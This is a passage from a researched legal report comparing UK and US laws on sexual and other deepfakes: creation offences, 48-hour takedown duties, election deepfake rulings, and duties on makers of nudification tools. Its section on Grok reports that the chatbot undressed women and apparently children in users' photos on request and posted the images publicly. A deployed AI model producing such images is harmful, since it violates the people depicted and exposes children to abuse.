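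The offence followed a 2022 report by the Law Commission, an independent body that advises on law reform. The commission had considered an offence of merely making a fake but decided against recommending one. In April 2024, two months after the letter, the Conservative government announced that it would create one anyway, through an amendment to its Criminal Justice Bill. The amendment required proof that the maker wanted to cause alarm, humiliation or distress, or to obtain sexual gratification. The bill fell after Rishi Sunak called a general election.

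Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge revived the idea that September with her own bill in the House of Lords, which based the offence on lack of consent and covered people who ask others to make a fake. She then sought the same changes through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and the Labour government agreed to make them in that bill. Section 138 of the resulting Act creates two offences: intentionally creating a purported intimate image of an adult, and intentionally requesting one. Both apply only if the person in the image did not consent and the accused did not reasonably believe that the person had.

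Holder (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Images & Purported Intimate Images Criminalised*, points out that the request alone is an offence, even if nobody produces the image. The accused can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse.

Section 138 goes further than the letter, which proposed penalties only for people who act knowingly. A man who carelessly assumes that his girlfriend won't mind can commit the offence. The penalties are modest, however, because only a magistrates' court can try the case and the maximum prison term is the one for summary offences.

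These offences began on 6 February 2026, when the Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought section 138 into force. A minister had signed the regulations on 15 January. Lawyers have given conflicting accounts. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* dates the offences to January 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* gives 6 February but says ministers made the regulations on 20 January. McNamara also gives 6 February, but wrongly writes that creating a sexual deepfake was already an offence under the Online Safety Act, which covered only sharing and threats to share.

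The difference of a few weeks matters because, around the turn of the year, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress women in photographs. This caused a public outcry. Parliament had passed the offence the previous June, but it wasn't yet in force. In *Intimate Image Abuse*, a written answer to a question about the delay, justice minister Levitt (2026) said that the usual procedure leaves time to manage the effects of a new offence. Criminal offences don't normally apply retrospectively, so anyone who made such an image in January and kept it private did not commit the creation offence. Anyone who shared it could still be prosecuted under the older law.

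A new offence also doesn't guarantee many prosecutions. McNamara's firm, which defends people accused of these crimes, says only 4% of reported intimate-image cases lead to a charge. Parliament has at least given prosecutors more time to prosecute the creation and request offences. They can bring a case within six months of receiving sufficient evidence, and no later than three years after the offence.

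Owen is the closest thing to a link between the British law and the letter's wider campaign, because ControlAI lists her among the supporters of its deepfakes work. Her endorsement shows that she agreed with ControlAI that the law should cover making a fake as well as sharing it, but not that ControlAI gave her the idea. Her public allies on the bill were specialists in violence against women, including the law professor Clare McGlynn, the group #NotYourPorn and the End Violence Against Women Coalition. ControlAI's list of results names no legislator who introduced its drafts, and ControlAI would have had strong reason to mention Owen's success if it had helped write her bill. It may have contributed privately, but the documented history can be explained without that.

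### Removal within 48 hours

Both countries now also require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid report, since a conviction alone doesn't take them down. The letter didn't ask for this duty, which falls on companies at the end of the supply chain. ControlAI's policy paper had mostly left those companies to existing UK law.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act created the American takedown duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after Trump signed the Act. The duty applies to sites and apps that mainly host users' material, and it covers real intimate images as well as fakes. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties. It sent warning letters to a dozen websites within a day or so of the deadline, according to Newsroom America.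 By September it was telling victims to report slow platforms through a dedicated website, in a notice published as Hays Post's *FTC* (2026).

Critics accepted the criminal offence much more readily than the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had spent years campaigning for laws against non-consensual intimate images, supported the offence but objected to the removal duty. Both the Initiative and EFF feared that people would use false reports to remove lawful material. A person requesting removal must state in good faith that the image is non-consensual, but the Act provides no specific penalty for lying and no procedure for the uploader to object. A platform that wrongly removes a picture in good faith is immune from liability, while one that wrongly keeps it may face FTC enforcement, so deleting is safer. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself,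 saying that nobody was treated worse online, which did not reassure the critics.

Similar doubts have come up over another bill, which would create a wider system for reporting AI deepfakes and having them removed. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill after several senators raised First Amendment concerns, which they thought they could resolve before a full vote.

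The British takedown rule is in section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which has been in force since 29 June 2026. It applies to search engines as well as social platforms, and it extends to copies that are "substantially the same", so a cropped picture should still be covered. It also handles doubtful reports better than the American law, because a company doesn't have to remove an image if it considers that the image is not an illegal intimate image, or that the person complaining is neither the victim nor acting for them.

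A company that breaks the duty can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to JMW. It also commits a crime if Ofcom, the communications regulator, formally orders it to comply and it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) warns that executives could go to prison. The new offence applies to whoever receives Ofcom's order, which will usually be the company, so prosecutors would have to use the Online Safety Act's separate rules on corporate officers to charge an executive.

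In late August, the courts' power to order offenders to delete their images still had no start date, so Kingsley Napley's statement that the whole Act would take effect on 29 June was incorrect. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that Parliament has provided for the creation and request offences to become "priority offences". Platforms would then have to take steps to prevent such images from appearing.

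Ofcom's enforcement so far relies on older duties. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) began in September, and by 26 October the regulator had opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it chose not to name. It had also contacted 25 high-risk services, some of which responded by blocking British visitors. The programme concentrates on hash matching, in which a platform computes a digital fingerprint of a known image and compares new uploads with it. This works well against reposts of the same image but can't detect a newly generated fake, because there is no fingerprint to match.

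In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2026), a Home Office minister, traces the British duty to an announcement by the Prime Minister on 19 February 2026 and an amendment from Baroness Owen, which led the government to promise its own version on 2 March. Hanson doesn't mention ControlAI or the open letter, though ministers seldom credit campaigners in such correspondence.

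### Fraud and elections

The letter's second demand covered every kind of harmful deepfake, but neither the United States nor the UK has a general offence of making or spreading one. This matters less for fraud, because existing laws apply whatever software the criminal used. Cloning a relative's voice to obtain money is wire fraud in the United States and fraud by false representation in the UK. The difficulty is usually finding the culprit, who may well be abroad.

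American regulators have adjusted older rules instead of creating new crimes. On 8 February 2024, two weeks before the letter, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under existing restrictions on robocalls. The FTC completed a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies the same month. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update that rule to address how platforms' advertising systems may help impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America.

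The letter's supporters have lost most clearly on election deepfakes. Texas made some of them a crime in 2019 and Minnesota followed in 2023, but the most important court rulings concern two civil laws that California passed in September 2024. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who maliciously distributed deceptive election material in the months around a vote. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such material. State assembly members Gail Pellerin and Marc Berman wrote the bills, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of the campaign group Common Cause, sponsored them.

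Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged AB 2839 in court almost immediately. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The law applied only to people who knew their material was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, a limit close to the letter's "knowingly", but this wasn't enough to make it constitutional. It covered false statements that were merely likely to damage a candidate's prospects, which is much broader than defamation, and it required parodies to carry a label so large that it could ruin the joke. Mendez thought the state had less restrictive remedies, such as answering a false video with accurate information.

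AB 2655 failed on different grounds: Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability. Congress can make exceptions to Section 230, so a federal law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes would avoid that conflict. It would still have to survive a First Amendment challenge, and a court would be much less sympathetic to a deadline for removing political speech than to one for removing a fake nude.

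British politicians have somewhat more protection, though again from laws that don't mention deepfakes. The Representation of the People Act 1983 prohibits false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct meant to affect an election's result. The Online Safety Act made it an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause "non-trivial" psychological or physical harm. A faked recording of a candidate abusing his staff might well break the 1983 Act, but one of him announcing an unpopular tax would probably break neither law.

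## Legal duties on those who make and supply deepfake tools

The letter's third demand was for a general duty on software developers and distributors to prevent harmful deepfakes. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has imposed one. Britain has come closest, with two new offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but these cover only sexual images. American rules for toolmakers are mostly state laws, and most apply only to tools built for abuse.

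### Tools for making child abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. The thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include an AI model's files. In England and Wales the offence also covers tools for making prohibited drawings and cartoons, while the Scottish version in the same Act covers only tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs.

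The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is guilty as well. British companies are also liable for what they do abroad.

Someone accused of possessing or supplying a tool has a defence if they can prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who was sent a tool without asking for it has a defence if they can prove that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Police, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom have defences for their own work. A website that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know that one of them was such a tool and removed it promptly on finding out. ControlAI's proposal would have gone further by requiring these hosts to monitor for abuse.

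A general image generator almost certainly falls outside section 72, even if people can get it to produce abuse images, because its developer didn't make it for that use. This seems deliberate. *New laws to crack down on AI-generated child sex abuse materials* (Jacques, 2025) reports that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced the offence in February 2025 as a ban on models "optimised" to create such images. An offender can make such a model by training an open-weight model further on photographs of abuse. Section 72 would cover that person and anyone who knowingly passed the altered model on, but not the developer of the original.

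This is a purpose test, which the deepfakes campaign had rejected. The test is less of a problem here than elsewhere, because the maker of a model tuned to produce child abuse images cannot claim that it was meant for a lawful market. But the developer of the original model still has no duty to make such tuning harder. Developers also have difficulty checking their own models, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate defence for technology testing.

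Section 72 was still not in force in late August 2026, almost 19 months after Cooper's announcement. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State chooses the start date for England and Wales, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose their own.

### Nudification tools

The second offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that generates "purported intimate images", the British legal term for fake nudes and other fabricated sexual pictures of a person. The maximum sentence is three years. Company officers are liable on the same terms as under section 72, and hosts of users' files have the same protection. Merely possessing a nudification tool is not an offence.

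Prosecutors must prove that the accused made, adapted, supplied or offered the tool, and that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the accused did so for use as a generator of such images. They don't have to show what the accused intended or knew, so the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026) calls these strict liability offences.

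The accused's main defence is then to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. The two departments defended this reversal of the usual burden of proof by arguing that a company knows what precautions it took, and that cases would be much harder to bring if prosecutors had to prove the absence of precautions.

An app that advertises itself as a way to undress anyone in a photograph would clearly fail the reasonable-person test. Its operator would need evidence of serious precautions, such as checking that users upload only pictures of themselves. A court would be unlikely to accept a tick-box where users promise that they have consent.

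Section 99 comes much closer than section 72 to what the campaign wanted. A company can't avoid it by claiming that its tool was only meant to help consenting adults, the loophole that had worried Miotti and Wasil. The ban covers image generators "irrespective of whether they are used to generate consensual or non-consensual intimate images", according to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The burden of proof is on the company, as the ControlAI paper seemed to propose. The standard of "all" reasonable steps is also stricter than ordinary negligence, though the section gives victims no right to sue.

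It is much less clear whether section 99 covers general-purpose models. The section plainly shouldn't cover Photoshop or a phone, because no reasonable person thinks that anyone sells them for making fake nudes. That answers the Electronic Frontier Foundation's main worry about laws of this kind. The hard case is a general image generator that places few limits on nudity. "All the circumstances" could include its advertising, its default settings and what most people do with it. A court might also consider whether the supplier kept offering a feature after learning that many people were abusing it. On that reading, a product could become illegal without any change to its code, and a developer would have trouble telling when that had happened.

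The Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will have to decide how far the reasonable-person test extends.

Enforcement against foreign operators will also be difficult. Section 99 applies in England and Wales and covers British nationals and companies acting abroad, but it does not extend to foreign companies that act entirely overseas. A foreign operator who supplies a tool to someone in London may well be committing the offence, but police would still have to find them and bring them to court.

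### The origins of the British ban

Hanson and Levitt, the ministers who sent that letter on 23 February 2026, gave two sources for section 99. One was an amendment tabled during the bill's committee stage in the House of Lords by Baroness Bertin, who had led an independent review of how the law regulates online pornography. The other was the government's strategy on violence against women and girls, which the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) dates to December 2025. The government had therefore promised a ban before the Grok scandal became a major political story in January, although the scandal may have sped up the ban.

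Hanson and Levitt mention neither ControlAI nor the open letter. The ControlAI paper and section 99 are similar in design: under both, a company is judged by the precautions it took rather than by its stated intentions. This similarity is the strongest argument for some influence, but British consumer and safety law has used "all reasonable precautions" defences for decades, and government lawyers did not need a campaign group to suggest one.

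### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Both offences depend on police finding and prosecuting a toolmaker. Section 248 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, could lead to duties that apply before anybody makes an illegal image. It lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. The power also covers the use of AI services to commit the priority offences that platforms must already work to prevent.

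The definition of an AI service is much broader than either offence. It includes any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that content is. A general chatbot therefore qualifies, whatever its developer's purpose. Regulations could require providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and could let Ofcom impose fines. They could also apply to foreign services with sufficient links to the UK.

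This is the British measure that most resembles the letter's third demand, and it could cover more than sexual images. Fraud is already a priority offence, so ministers could require a voice-cloning company to guard against scams. Open-weight models would remain a problem because a copy on someone's own computer is not an internet service, although a website that runs such a model for its visitors is.

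Ministers wanted the power because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that count as search services or as platforms where users share content, but not others that answer only from their underlying model. They explained this gap in a second *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, dated 2 March 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists three conditions for falling outside the Act: users can't interact with one another through the service, the chatbot doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it doesn't generate pornography.

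Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further, and on 18 March they voted for amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the government preferred regulation to prosecution and was likely to oppose the amendments in the Commons. Osborne Clarke lists no such offence in its summary of the finished Act and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

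The government doesn't appear to have used the power by October 2026. That month, *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still listed only search services and services for sharing users' content as falling within the law. Both Houses must approve any regulations. By 31 December 2026, ministers must either lay draft regulations before Parliament or report to it on their progress, so they could meet the deadline without imposing any duties on AI companies.

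### American law

No federal statute, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, requires AI developers to prevent their products from making deepfakes. A developer could still be prosecuted for its own part in a crime or sued under general tort law.

The NO FAKES Act would go somewhat further by giving everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, including nonsexual ones. Its sponsors revised it in May 2026, and it remains a bill. The version they introduced in April 2025 would have made the supplier of a product liable if the product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of particular people, if it had little other commercial purpose, or if the supplier marketed it for that use.

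All three tests depend on the tool's purpose. Under the 2025 wording, ElevenLabs would probably not have been liable for the Biden robocall, because it had built a general voice-cloning tool and many customers had lawful uses for it. A website selling a ready-made Biden voice would have faced a much greater risk of liability.

Tennessee already has a similar law, the ELVIS Act, which lets people sue the supplier of a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, before the open letter, and the governor signed it a month after the letter appeared. Musicians were its most prominent supporters. Texas has an even narrower rule, in force since January 2026, which prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes, so it doesn't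 cover a developer with any other genuine purpose.

California has done more against the businesses that keep nudification sites running. AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims sue people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the making or sharing of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. A company that provides hosting, payment processing or other support to a service whose primary purpose is making these deepfakes risks liability if it continues after receiving evidence of what the service does. Public prosecutors can sue too, so enforcement doesn't depend on victims hiring lawyers.

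This law covers parts of the supply chain not mentioned in the letter, such as payment processors. A nudification site can change its name quickly, but it still needs a company to process card payments. The approach also avoids some of the difficulty of regulating general-purpose companies, since a payment processor only has to respond once it has evidence about a particular customer and doesn't have to predict every misuse of its service.

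The bill originated in San Francisco, whose city attorney, David Chiu, sponsored it. In August 2024, he had sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Chiu relied on California's existing law against unfair business practices, which prohibits companies from profiting by unlawful conduct. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The lawsuit is good evidence that older laws can work against dedicated nudification sites, but enforcing them requires a public lawyer with the time to trace the sites' owners.

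A Minnesota bill had the broadest test. The version Senator Erin Maye Quade introduced in 2025 would have required anyone who controlled a website, app or program to prevent people from using it to "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, with a penalty of up to $500,000 for each use. The test was what a service allowed people to do, so a general image generator could violate it as easily as a dedicated site. This avoids the weakness of a purpose test but is open to the free-speech and Section 230 challenges that defeated California's election laws. Section 230 would offer less protection here, because an AI company's own model produces the image.

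### What Grok exposed

Grok is the best test of these laws because it is a general-purpose chatbot that people used for nudification on an enormous scale. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

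X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The British regulator Ofcom investigated whether X had taken proportionate steps to protect its users, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The legal response to AI generated sexual deepfakes*. The Online Safety Act clearly applies to content on X, because X is a social network. But Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against the nudification tool itself, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*. In February the government announced that it would extend the rules to chatbots, a plan that PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* linked directly to Grok.

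The newer British offences would not clearly have covered Grok either. Section 72 wouldn't apply even to the images of children, because Grok's developer, xAI, didn't make or adapt it to produce them. Under section 99, prosecutors could argue that once xAI knew how people were using the feature and kept it running, a reasonable person would conclude that the company was supplying a nudification tool. xAI would reply that most people use Grok for other purposes. Many of the images also showed women in bikinis and may not count as intimate images in law.

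The American purpose tests would fail for the same reason. xAI did not develop Grok solely to make illegal images, and making them is not the service's primary purpose. California's rule on reckless assistance is more promising, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January 2026.

Under the duty in the open letter, the case against xAI would have been straightforward. A plain request was often enough, so users often had no safeguard to circumvent. The company's changes in January are strong evidence that it could have taken precautions before releasing the feature. A court applying the letter's "too easily circumvented" test would have much more difficulty with a user who disguises a request or splits it into several harmless-looking edits. But a law can cover a product that digitally undresses strangers on request without settling those harder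 cases.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban reportedly depends on whether a system has adequate safeguards. If regulators apply it that way, a general-purpose chatbot like Grok could violate it even if no one proves what the chatbot was made for.
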